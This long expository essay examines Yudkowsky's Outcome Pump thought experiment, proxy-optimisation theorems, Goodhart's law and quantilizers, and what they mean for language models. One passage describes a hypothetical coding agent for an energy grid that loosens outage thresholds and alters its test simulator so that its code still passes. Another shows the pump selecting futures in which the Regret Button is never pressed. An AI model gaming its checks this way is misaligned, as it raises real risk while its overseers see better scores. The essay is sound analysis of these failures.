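# The Hidden Complexity of Wishes: The Outcome Pump Argument and Language Models

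## The 2007 essay and the machine it imagines

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is a short 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, he imagined a machine called the Outcome Pump that makes any stated condition come true. A user in a wheelchair asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and it does, but she dies. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe with such a machine unless it contains the whole of human morality. A wish here means any instruction, condition or score that someone gives to a system that then searches for a way to satisfy it. Much of what people now do with AI involves wishes in this sense.

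Writers on AI risk still cite the essay, but they now disagree about it. Language models, programs trained on large amounts of human writing, often act on what a person means and not just on the literal request. Some writers conclude that the problem the essay describes is largely solved. Yudkowsky and others reply that the essay was never about whether a machine could understand people. To judge between them, readers need a fairly exact idea of what the machine in the essay does.

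### Genies and the people who write wishes for them

Yudkowsky's target was the Open-Source Wish Project, a collaborative attempt to word wishes so precisely that a genie could find no loophole in them. Its founders assumed the genie would be malicious and looking for one. *Personal Universes* (2019), a paper on aligning AI with many people at once, describes the project as defunct and lists some of the wishes it attempted, including immortality, happiness, true love and omnipotence. Yudkowsky's essay opens with part of the project's "Wish For Immortality 1.1", which asks for a body that heals three standard deviations faster than the average for the medicine of the day, and that no illness will disable for more than ten consecutive days or fifteen days in any year. *Personal Universes* reproduces another passage from the project, which lets the wisher die by saying "I wish to be dead" five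 times without interruption and ties the words "year" and "day" to the ISO standard definitions as of 2006.

Yudkowsky thought it futile to try to make a wish safe by drafting it carefully. He wrote that there are three kinds of genies: those to whom a person can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for," those for which no wish is safe, and those that are not very powerful or intelligent. If genies divide this way, careful drafting is almost useless, because it is unnecessary with the first kind and cannot make a wish safe with the second.

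### The Outcome Pump

The Outcome Pump is Yudkowsky's example of a genie for which no wish is safe. It contains a small time machine that rewinds the world whenever events fail to match what the user specified. If the user points its sensors at a coin, specifies heads, and flips the coin, it lands heads. Had it landed tails, time would have reset and the flip would have happened again. Yudkowsky adds, citing unnamed physicists, that a future containing a reset is inconsistent and therefore never happens, so the user need not worry about discarded copies of themselves.

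The pump cannot break the laws of physics, and if the user asks for something too improbable, the time machine breaks down before the outcome arrives. Everything the pump brings about could therefore have happened anyway.

A plain condition allows only two verdicts on a future, reset or no reset. For finer control the user sets a *future function*, a rule that gives each possible future its own chance of a reset. Take a fair coin, with a reset chance of 99% if it lands heads and 1% if it lands tails. Heads and tails come up equally often, but only one in a hundred heads survives, while ninety-nine in a hundred tails do. The odds for the flip that the user finally sees are 99 to 1 in favor of tails. (It is easy to get this backwards. The numbers count against an outcome, so a high reset chance makes a future rare.)

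The same rule can push a quantity upward without the user having to know or specify its maximum. For a mysterious machine that spits out money, Yudkowsky suggests a reset chance of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The $10 outcome then survives once in a hundred million tries and the $100 outcome once in ten million, which gives the larger payout a tenfold advantage.

### The burning building

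In the essay's scenario, the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building. The user cannot go in after her, and nobody is near enough to hear a shout, but the user has the Outcome Pump in their pocket.

The user of the Outcome Pump has to build a wish out of 3D scans of the immediate surroundings and some pattern-matching software, because the machine does not accept sentences. To specify whom the wish is about, the user holds up a photograph of their mother's head and shoulders, has the software find the match, and then selects the rest of her body by treating it as one connected object. The user defines the goal by her distance from the center of the building, so that the chance of a reset falls as she gets farther away. The user also cries "Get my mother out of the building!", but only for luck, and presses Enter.

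At first nothing seems to happen, and the user looks around for a fire truck or a strong, fast runner. Then the gas main under the building explodes. The blast throws the mother's shattered body into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the building's former center, so the outcome scores very well on the measure the user entered.

The pump has a safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button on its side. Every future function automatically gives a reset chance of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button, so outcomes bad enough to make the user press it should almost never occur. The user cannot remember ever pressing it. As the user starts to reach for it, a flaming beam falls from the sky and crushes them. The future function penalizes pressing the button, but it does not distinguish between a user who leaves it alone because they are content and one who never presses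 it because they are dead.

Yudkowsky then has the user patch the future function so that it also gives a near-certain reset to any future in which the building's materials are spread over too large a volume. This rules out the explosion, but the mother instead falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. He also writes an unfinished draft of the wish that the Open-Source Wish Project might have produced. It defines a mother as the woman who shares half the wisher's genes and gave birth to them, then excludes exploding the building, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to bring out the body.

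He then concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The essay ends with the words "Just run the genie," because a genie that shared all of the wisher's standards of judgment would be safe, and the wisher would not have to tell it anything.

Two details in this story seem incidental but have turned out to matter a great deal. First, the Outcome Pump is not sentient. It only resets time. It has no attitude toward the mother or the user, and it does not twist the wish as the Open-Source Wish Project expected its genie to. Second, its interface does not take English. The pump cannot use the cry of "Get my mother out of the building!" and receives only a matched photograph and a distance. The explosion therefore cannot be a misunderstanding, because the machine has no ability to understand the wish.

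Critics can use these details to argue that the disaster depends on a crude interface, and that a machine that accepted instructions in English and understood what a rescue was would never have ended up with so poor a goal. Defenders can reply that Yudkowsky made the interface crude on purpose, because his subject was how much a goal has to contain, regardless of how much the machine can understand. Yudkowsky made this second argument himself in a note he added to the top of the essay in May 2024.

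### Older warnings

Stories about wishes that come true badly are much older than the essay. The best-known modern example is W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902), in which a sergeant-major shows the White family a mummified paw that grants three wishes to each of three men. Mr. White wishes for two hundred pounds. The next day, he and his wife learn that their son Herbert has been killed by machinery at work, and Herbert's employer offers them two hundred pounds in compensation.

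The sergeant-major had warned that the wishes came true so naturally that one might put them down to coincidence. The Outcome Pump's results can look like coincidence too, since gas mains under burning buildings do sometimes explode. But in Jacobs's story, a holy man put the spell on the talisman to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it come to sorrow, so what happens to the Whites is a lesson. Yudkowsky kept the shape of the tale but removed the intent to teach, so in his version a search and a badly chosen measure are enough to cause the harm.

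Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, had applied the tale to automation long before. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) retold Jacobs's story alongside the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom fetches water until it nearly drowns him. He observed that magic in such tales carries out wishes literally, and he expected machines to follow their instructions the same way. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points but lose the country if the rules of victory did not match what the country really wanted. Wiener warned that before starting such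 a machine, people should make sure that the goal they have given it is the one they actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

He gave two reasons why things might go wrong. One was speed, because a person who understands too late what a machine is doing cannot stop it in time. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat the people who wrote them after ten to twenty hours of play and training. The other was incomplete communication about the purpose between two "agencies essentially foreign to each other". Yudkowsky's story makes both problems harder. The Regret Button is an off switch of sorts, but quicker reactions would not have saved the user, because the pump selects for futures in which nobody presses it. Better communication would not have helped either, because the pump cannot understand what the user tells it.

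### Optimizers, interpreters and language models

Two terms help explain what went wrong at the fire. An *optimizer* searches among possible outcomes or plans and selects those that score high on a given measure. The Outcome Pump is an optimizer, and it doesn't need a mind to be one. An *interpreter* works out what a person meant by a request. A firefighter who hears "get my mother out" interprets it without noticing, and understands that she should come out alive, soon and, if possible, unhurt. The pump has no interpreter to add these conditions.

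A *proxy* is a measure that someone uses in place of what they really want. Distance from the building stands in for the mother's safety, and a press of the Regret Button stands in for the user's regret. Both are reasonable choices. For example, a woman forty yards from a fire is usually safer than a woman inside it. But the proxy and the real aim differ in cases that nobody had in mind, and a strong optimizer is good at reaching those cases. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the possible outcomes or plans have before any selection. For the fair coin, each side has a probability of one half. For the burning building, the prior would include how likely a gas main explosion was, compared with the prompt arrival of a fire crew, before anybody touched the pump. Yudkowsky gives no figures for these probabilities.

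A language model can fill more than one of these roles because of how developers make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers by more than a hundred experts, explains that such systems learn from data rather than depending on hand-written instructions. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights. Developers don't type in a list of special cases the way the pump's user tried to.

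*Pretraining* is the first stage of training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes this stage. The model receives the beginning of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. Anthropic's shorter companion piece, *The persona selection model*, compares the result to an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine. Predicting well requires other abilities. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs a way to multiply. To continue a story, it needs some representation of what the characters want and believe. Marks and colleagues print a passage completed by a model with only this stage of training, in which Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself,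 and he gives her a lukewarm reference. Human writing also contains many rescues, and the rescuer blows up the building in very few of them. Pretraining therefore looks like a possible source of an interpreter, and of a prior that favors what people would actually do.

*Post-training* turns this predictor into an assistant. A pretrained model can serve as a rough assistant if a developer gives it a dialogue with a helpful assistant and has it write the assistant's next reply. One early prompt put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The model is still only predicting text at this point. Developers then change the model's weights to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model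 further on datasets that developers select for a task or for people's preferences. Reinforcement learning changes the training goal from predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) to maximizing a cumulative score.

That change makes the Outcome Pump relevant again, because a training process that searches for high-scoring behavior is an optimizer, and the score is a wish in the sense defined above. The score is usually a proxy, because developers can rarely measure helpfulness or harmlessness directly. This part of training has been growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more pretraining. Anthropic also reports that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025 and expects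 the trend to continue.

The pump's user could only shout the wish for luck, because the pump cannot understand language. A person today can type the same sentence to a language model that has trained on more accounts of fires than any firefighter could read. Do models trained on human text now fill in what a wish leaves out, or was Yudkowsky's argument about something else?

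## The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky wrote the essay as a story with commentary and never set out its premises in order. Language models might undermine some of those premises and leave others untouched, so it helps to separate them. The argument has roughly five steps:

1. A wish names a few features of an outcome. The user at the fire named one, the mother's distance from the center of the building.
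2. A powerful search reaches outcomes that the wisher never considered, because people do not generate plans they would reject.
3. Many outcomes that satisfy the wish are bad in features it does not name, such as whether the mother is alive.
4. Nobody can tell in advance which of their values they will need in order to judge the path that the search takes.
5. A patch records one judgment about one kind of outcome, so a wisher who repairs the wish by patching it ends up writing an endless lookup table.

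Together they lead to Yudkowsky's conclusion that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The *complexity claim* is that human values have many parts that do not reduce to one or two simple ones. The *selection claim* is that partial specifications fail under strong selection, because a search that optimizes hard for some of the things a person cares about will damage others. The *completeness claim* is that a genie is safe only if it shares all of the wisher's values.

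Steps 1 to 3 support the selection claim whether or not values are complex. A person who cared about only two things and told the genie about one would already be in trouble. Complexity matters at step 4, because someone with only two values would know in advance what to check. It also makes the patching in step 5 long. The completeness claim needs all five steps, plus an assumption about what "safe" means.

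Yudkowsky supports the complexity claim mostly with questions. The user would rather have a fireman escort the mother out than have a giant purple monster seize her, but would choose the monster over letting her burn. Is the rescue still worth it if the family dog dies fetching help? What if a convicted murderer dies, and does it matter if he dies trying to save her? Would her life be worth the loss of every copy of Bach's *Little Fugue in G Minor*? It is hard to name a single quantity that would settle all these questions. But they do not show how long a full description of someone's values would have to be, which depends on how one measures length.

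### The plans people leave out

The wish "Get my mother out of the building" sounds safer than it is because a human listener would never consider blowing the building up. Yudkowsky supports this step with an example from biology. Some early biologists, among them Wynne-Edwards, Allee and Brereton, held that group selection (natural selection acting on whole groups of animals) could favor small populations, and that individuals would then evolve to limit their own breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. An animal that eats the others' young keeps the group small while still reproducing, so it leaves more offspring than one that holds back from breeding. Yudkowsky argues that the biologists saw only the solutions they would have used themselves.

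The parallel with the pump is close. Selection favored a low number, both restraint and cannibalism could produce it, and no mind chose between them. But this is a single episode, and the biologists may have been wrong because they misjudged how selection works, not because cannibalism was too ugly to think of. People can also come up with horrible plans when they try, as Yudkowsky did with the gas main example.

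A weaker form of step 2 can survive these doubts. A strong enough search will find bad plans that a person did not list, however long the list is. Yudkowsky notes that a chimpanzee would not think of detonating a nuclear weapon, and a nuclear explosion would move the mother farther from the building than the gas main explosion would.

### What happens to the features a wish omits

Steps 2 and 3 imply that a strong search will sacrifice whatever the wish leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a mathematical model in which this claim can be proved or refuted.

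In the model, a human cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A robot is given a proxy that depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so once these are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot moves from one feasible state to the next and eventually maximizes the proxy. The model assumes nothing else about the robot, such as malice or a particular algorithm.

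The first proof shows that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If the mother's health were still above its floor, the robot could raise its score by giving up a little of her health and using the freed resources to increase distance, so the process would not have settled.

A second theorem concerns how far the human's utility can fall. It applies when no one can change the world without limit in any direction and have it stay both feasible and acceptable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact.) Under that condition, for any proxy that omits something and any level of utility, however bad, there is a floor low enough that optimizing the proxy brings the human down to that level. The guarantee does not hold without the condition.

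Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated this with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the score. Total utility rose at first, leveled off and then fell below its starting level. The same happened with every other pair of attributes.

### A fixed budget at the fire

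The burning building can be modeled in the same way. Suppose a rescue has six units of some resource to divide among the mother's distance from the fire (d), her health (h) and the neighbors' safety (n), so that d + h + n cannot exceed 6. Suppose each feature causes a loss that halves with every unit added. The user wants the total loss, 2⁻ᵈ + 2⁻ʰ + 2⁻ⁿ, to be small, but the wish mentions only d. A negative value of h or n stands for damage done to gain more distance, for example by a bigger explosion.

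| State | Distance | Health | Neighbors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the wish | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Best possible division | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Greatest distance, floors at 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2.02 |
| Greatest distance, floors at −5 | 16 | −5 | −5 | 64 |
| Greatest distance, floors at −10 | 26 | −10 | −10 | 2,048 |

At first, moving one unit from health and one from the neighbors into distance cuts the loss from 1.25 to 0.75, and a user who watched only this stage would think the wish was a good one. But the pump keeps going because its score keeps rising, and by the time it has moved everything into distance, the user is worse off than at the start. The last two rows, which illustrate the second theorem, have the same score and differ only in how much damage is possible.

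### When omission does no harm

The result depends on its assumptions, and several ordinary situations break them.

Competition between the features matters most. If health and the neighbors' safety each had their own supply of three units, the pump could raise distance to 6 without reducing either, and the loss would fall to 0.27. Selecting for a high score would then neither protect nor harm the mother's health, which would depend on the prior. Sometimes the features help each other. If the mother gets out faster when she can walk, selecting for distance also favors outcomes in which she can still walk.

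The result also depends on the floors. If nothing in the situation could push health or the neighbors' safety below 2, the pump would stop at two units each, which is the best division in the table. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving the omitted attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal."

They also prove that if the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitably built proxy is a real gain. This helps little in the fire, because all six units are already in use and holding health and the neighbors' safety fixed would leave the mother inside. With two spare units, she could get out without reducing either. Another of their remedies is for the human to replace the proxy at short intervals, which works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts.

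Work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, points to a similar dependence on circumstances. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that over-optimizing a measure can be useless or actively harmful, depending on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are rare but not vanishingly rare. Their analysis treated the gap as independent of the goal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and found that dependence between goal and gap does not change the kind of effect when extreme values of both are very rare. They also give an example in which extreme gaps are more common and over-optimization does occur.

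The fire looks like one of the harmful cases, since firefighters do not throw people hundreds of yards and the greatest distances come from explosions. But not every measure has such extremes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also cautions that stronger optimization does not always make a proxy fail, and that the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

### Naming every feature is not enough

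In another respect, the theorem understates the problem, because it covers only proxies that leave attributes out. Neth (2026) objected in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a proxy might mention everything a person cares about and still be simpler than the person's real values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up that case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*.

Cross and colleagues consider proxies that rise with every attribute the human cares about but can weight those attributes wrongly. They focus on the frontier, the set of states where improving one attribute means giving up some of another. They proved that for each state on the frontier, including the one the human likes least, some proxy of this kind ranks that state highest. In their example, a restaurant's AI system is scored on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the score is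 badly weighted, the system can still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

This can also happen in the fire example. Suppose the user names all three features but gives distance too much weight, entering the score 2d + h + n. With floors at 0, the pump scores highest by spending all six units on distance, and the loss is 2.02, the same as if the user had never mentioned health or the neighbors. Step 3 should therefore cover features that the user names but weights badly.

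Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but they acknowledge that they don't prove a training process is likely to produce one. They also note that no harmful proxy of this kind exists for some sets of feasible states, though they consider those sets unnatural.

### Why patches pile up

A user who sees the gas main explode can forbid explosions. In Yudkowsky's account, the user does this because they foresee that an explosion would kill their mother and do not want her to die. Nobody has a stored rule against blowing up burning buildings with their mother inside, so they have to derive it from more general things they care about. The patch contains only the derived rule, without the values and reasoning that produced it, so it does not help when the mother falls from a window.

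He compares this to building a calculator by typing in facts one at a time. Each fact is correct, but the machine can't add, so a programmer who has entered that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty still has to enter that fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers objectives that judge an AI system only by outcomes. It argues that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, so no single disaster is inevitable, but that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

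They also derive a lower limit on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain. In simplified form:

bits needed ≥ (1 / p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one given outcome. D is a KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between acceptable performance and what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. D grows roughly with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The designer has to list roughly 1/p safe outcomes, because most will turn out to be unreachable.

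Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary goal is 0.001 and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, so the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could manage. Marklund and colleagues have much larger cases in mind, such as an AI agent that maintains a company's software. They suggest that specifying one outcome for that agent might take terabytes and that the list might run to millions or billions of outcomes.

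The main theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other, so learning that one explosion is bad gives no information about the next. Under that assumption an objective has to be something like a lookup table, and the theorem shows how large the table must be. But people generalize from one case to another, and someone who knows why the gas main explosion was bad also knows what is wrong with a nuclear weapon. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the total could stay enormous, but only if a whole group is about as hard to reach as a single member. The mathematics is therefore a strong argument against patching, but a weaker one against objectives that generalize as people do.

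Patches might also accumulate through trial and error, as they do with most technology. A commenter on the essay argued that the makers of a real Outcome Pump would refine it this way before it reached users. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough pump could produce still more powerful pumps. Fixes that worked while the pump was weaker than its user might then fail once it was stronger.

### From some values to all of them

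Even if all five steps are right, the completeness claim does not quite follow. Under step 4, nobody knows which values a wish will involve, but a given wish need not involve all of them. Most rescues, for example, do not put Bach's music at risk. Reaching "an entire human morality" requires the further premise that a wish is safe only if it could not go badly wrong whatever path the search took. Leaving out any value is then a risk, because the search might take a path that violates it.

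A small example from Cross and colleagues shows how strict the standard is. An AI system controls two switches at a railroad junction, and two trains crash in one of the four possible states. The system's values match human values exactly in the other three states, but it ranks the crash highest, so a strong optimizer with these values causes the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, a wrong value for even one state can be enough to cause this kind of failure. In that model, only an exact copy of human values is guaranteed to prevent it.

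The completeness claim has good support as a claim about guarantees against a strong and unrestricted search, but it is much weaker as a claim about what is likely to happen. The argument does not show that someone who accepts a small risk, or finds a way to restrict the search, needs the whole of morality.

### Do programmers ever make wishes?

*Using computers to find a cure*, a 2013 LessWrong post, argues that real programming "does not map to genies and wishes in any way." To use an optimization algorithm, a programmer has to build a simplified model of human cells and write a formula that scores what happens in it, instead of typing in "cure cancer." The post suggests multiplying the fraction of cancer cells that a treatment disrupts by the fraction of healthy cells that it leaves alone. The algorithm then looks for chemicals that score well. The result may surprise the programmer, but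 according to the post, stories about genies will not help anyone predict how.

That formula is still a wish in the sense used here, and its second factor is already a patch, included because a chemical that killed every cell would score very well on the first. The score also omits whatever the cell model omits, which might include the cost of the drug or its effect on the patient's mood.

The post is more persuasive about the search. An algorithm that can only choose chemicals in a simulated cell can't blow up a hospital, however badly someone wrote the score. This restricts step 2, and many useful programs have the same restriction. In the comments, another user asked about AI systems that would find a cure, produce it, and deliver it to everyone who needed it. A system with that job has to act in the world, so its designers can't rely on a small model to exclude the bad options.

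People now give AI systems jobs of that kind. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, as a lossy version of what the user intends. The prompt leaves out unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted and alternatives they had already rejected. An agent can therefore follow the prompt to the letter and still violate the user's intention.

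Marklund and colleagues imagine a case with higher stakes, in which a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes the tests. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

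The objection has therefore lost much of its force since 2013, because people now type wishes in plain English to systems that can act on them. *Using computers to find a cure* treated finding the connections that a careless wisher had missed, such as the one between "cure cancer" and "kill everyone," as a separate and very difficult problem. But unlike the Outcome Pump, a language model trained on a lot of medical text already contains the information that a cure is supposed to leave the patient alive.

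## What the Outcome Pump selects from

The Outcome Pump selects from futures that could have happened without it, and some of these were much more likely than others before the user pressed Enter. The danger of a wish therefore depends on these prior probabilities as well as on its wording.

### How resets change the odds

Let P(w) be the prior chance of a future w, and r(w) the chance that the pump resets it. Then 1 − r(w) is the chance that the pump keeps it, or its *keep-chance*. On a single run, w happens and survives with probability P(w) × (1 − r(w)). If a reset occurs, the next run starts with the same chances as before. The chance that the user ends up in w is therefore

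P(w) × (1 − r(w)) / Z

where Z is the sum of P × (1 − r) over all possible futures, or in other words the chance that any one run survives. (The division by Z comes from adding up the chance of getting w on the first run, on the second run after one reset, and so on.) On average the pump needs 1/Z runs.

Statisticians call this procedure rejection sampling. If the pump always keeps futures that satisfy the wish and always resets the others, the result is the prior distribution conditioned on the wish coming true. Futures in which the wish fails get probability zero, and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up so that they add to one. Yudkowsky described the machine similarly, as "pouring probability into some outcomes, draining it from others."

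The odds between two futures are their prior odds multiplied by the ratio of their chances of being kept. The future function for Yudkowsky's money machine makes a $100 payout ten times as likely to be kept as a $10 payout. But if $10 payouts are a thousand times as common before selection, the user will still get $10 a hundred times as often as $100. A future function that favors high values makes them the likely result only if it is steep enough to overcome their rarity.

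The same formula covers Yudkowsky's rule that the pump breaks down when a wish is too improbable. A breakdown ends the resets, so its keep-chance is 1. If the pump breaks down with probability f on each run and satisfies the wish with probability Z, it will break down before delivering with probability f / (f + Z). The pump's reliability therefore limits how improbable an outcome it can deliver. A pump that breaks down once in a billion runs will nearly always deliver a one-in-a-million outcome but almost never a one-in-a-trillion outcome.

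### The fire in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that without the pump the mother has a 69.99% chance of staying inside the building, a 30% chance of an ordinary rescue and a 0.01% chance of being thrown out by an explosion.

If the wish is only that she end up outside, the pump resets every future in which she stays inside and keeps the rest. Of the futures it keeps, about 0.03% (0.0001 / 0.3001) involve an explosion. In the others, she gets out the way people usually get out of burning buildings.

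Now suppose that the user scores her distance from the building instead, and that the keep-chance rises very steeply with distance.

| Future | Prior | Keep-chance | Prior × keep-chance | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays inside | 0.6999 | 0.000001 | 0.0000007 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary rescue | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 23% |
| Explosion | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 77% |

The explosion is now the most likely result, although nothing about the fire has changed. A rescue was originally 3,000 times as likely as an explosion, so the explosion becomes more likely than a rescue only if the future function favors it by more than 3,000 to 1. Here the function favors it by 10,000 to 1.

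Yudkowsky does not say whether the user in the essay would have set so steep a function. If the chance of keeping an outcome rose in proportion to distance, as it does with money in his other example, and an explosion threw the user's mother ten times as far as a rescuer would take her, the chance of an explosion would be only about 0.3%. For it to reach 77%, the chance of keeping an outcome would have to rise with roughly the fourth power of distance.

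A plain wish can also be dangerous if good outcomes are rare enough. Suppose the nearest fire crew is half an hour away, so an ordinary rescue has a 1 in 100,000 chance, while an explosion has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Wishing only for the mother to be outside then produces an explosion about 91% of the time. A low chance of rescue fits the story reasonably well, because the user is alone and out of earshot of anyone who could help.

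### Ordinary rescues are common

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay made versions of this point. An early one proposed keeping only the Regret Button and making it active by default, so that the pump would reset every future unless a satisfied user typed a long password. This commenter conceded that the user's brain might spontaneously rewire itself so that they hated their mother, but thought a proper rescue was much more likely.

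In another exchange, one commenter imagined a military plane crashing nearby and its nuclear weapon going off. The commenter wrote that everyday actions carry a slim chance of killing many people and that a pump would magnify that chance terribly. Someone else replied that such catastrophes are very rare among the possible outcomes and that the pump would also magnify the chance of getting the wish with only trivial side effects.

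The reply is correct for plain wishes. If a wish had a prior chance p of coming true, conditioning on it multiplies the chance of every future that satisfies it by 1/p. A wish that had a 30% chance can therefore make a nuclear accident at most 3.3 times as likely, raising a one-in-a-billion chance to about three in a billion. But a wish with a one-in-a-million chance can make an accident a million times as likely, and a steep future function can have a similar effect even when the wish is modest.

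Thomas Kwa pressed the objection in a later discussion of the essay with Oliver Habryka. The essay's conclusion, that no wish is safe with the pump, implies that even a machine that only resets time will subvert what its user wants. Kwa thought this was false. He argued that if future AI systems turn out to be unsafe, it will be because they apply too much optimization.

A plain wish for something fairly likely adds little danger, so "No wish is safe" looks too strong as a description of the pump. But people have little use for an Outcome Pump when what they want will probably happen anyway. If an outcome has probability p without the pump, wishing for it makes it 1/p times as likely, which is why the pump is useful. The same wish can make a disaster at most 1/p times as likely.

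### What would physics supply?

The calculations above use a prior that resembles a person's expectations about fires. Habryka replied to Kwa that the pump instead reruns the physical world, and the range of things that can happen differently in the next five minutes may not resemble a list of typical rescues. If no fire truck was on its way when the user pressed Enter, rerunning those five minutes will probably not put one outside the door.

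Habryka's best guess was that the pump would find something like the smallest total movement of particles that achieves the wish. He thought this would favor a local chain reaction that ends in an explosion over a large-scale change such as a fire crew arriving earlier. He said he couldn't prove it.

Another participant doubted that small movements favor explosions, because brains and electronics are also sensitive to tiny disturbances. A small change might corrupt the pump's own sensors, lead the firefighters to leave earlier, or make the mother jump out of the window. Habryka thought that brains have too much redundancy to be easily influenced this way. Nobody in the discussion could calculate which of these routes was most likely.

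The disagreement depends partly on how much can vary between one run and the next. In a deterministic world, every rerun would be identical, so the pump needs some source of randomness. In *Will quantum randomness affect the 2028 election* (2024), Kwa asked whether quantum events create more than 0.1% uncertainty about the result of a presidential election four years away. Kwa thought they did, because chaotic systems amplify tiny disturbances. Habryka thought that large-scale patterns would survive and that an all-knowing observer could use them to predict the winner.

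Most respondents sided with Kwa. One estimated that a two-inch rainstorm over one Florida county in 2000 would have shifted the margin by 634 votes toward Al Gore, who lost the state by 537. If that is right, a pump with enough time could change the result of a presidential election by making it rain, and nobody would notice anything odd.

But a fire lasts only minutes. Kwa estimated that disturbances in the weather double about every four days, so five minutes would leave the weather practically unchanged. Smaller systems may diverge much sooner. In *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds*, Kwa (2024) imagined a sealed one-meter cube of argon in which someone moves a single atom by one angstrom, about the width of an atom. One commenter argued that after twenty seconds only the statistics of the gas could be predicted, not its exact arrangement. Another thought that waves in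 the gas might preserve some usable evidence. If the first commenter is right, flames and smoke could differ from one rerun to the next long before the traffic did, which would give some support to Habryka's view that the pump would find its solutions inside the building.

The essay does not settle what the pump selects from. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful enough pump might make aliens show up by coincidence at the right moment. Those aliens would have had to set out long before the user pressed Enter, so rerunning the last few minutes could not bring them. One participant concluded that the pump is magic and samples from what a well-informed user ought to expect, given the evidence. On that reading, the base rates of rescues and explosions matter.

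### The wish or the sampler

Even if physics does favor strange routes, critics can reply that the bizarre outcomes come from building a machine that samples from a bizarre, inhuman distribution, and that the wish itself may be perfectly good. Habryka said he read the essay roughly this way. In his view, physics is such a distribution, and so are many others that people might sample from.

The numbers partly support the critics, since nobody can call a wish safe or unsafe without knowing the prior. The same request, that the mother be outside, led to an explosion 0.03% of the time with one prior and 91% with another.

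The first prior was so much better because rescues are far more common than explosions in real fires. They are more common because towns pay for fire crews, the crews train to bring people out alive, and neighbors call them. Those people care about more than distance. When the pump selects an ordinary rescue, the mother benefits from values that were left out of the wish but that other people have already acted on. A defender of Yudkowsky can therefore say that the prior supplies the missing values. That is still a real concession, because the wisher does not have to write them down.

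### Quantilizers

If a good prior can protect someone who makes a careless wish, a designer might build a system around one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a 2016 paper on what she called *quantilizers*. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's announcement *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system told to win money on the stock market. A system that simply maximizes its winnings does not take into account whether it might accidentally cause a crash.

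A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of actions with probabilities that the designer trusts, such as the actions that competent people would take. It ranks these actions by the stated goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random according to their original probabilities, rather than looking for the best action. With q = 0.1, it chooses from the best tenth. *When to use quantilization* gives essentially this definition.

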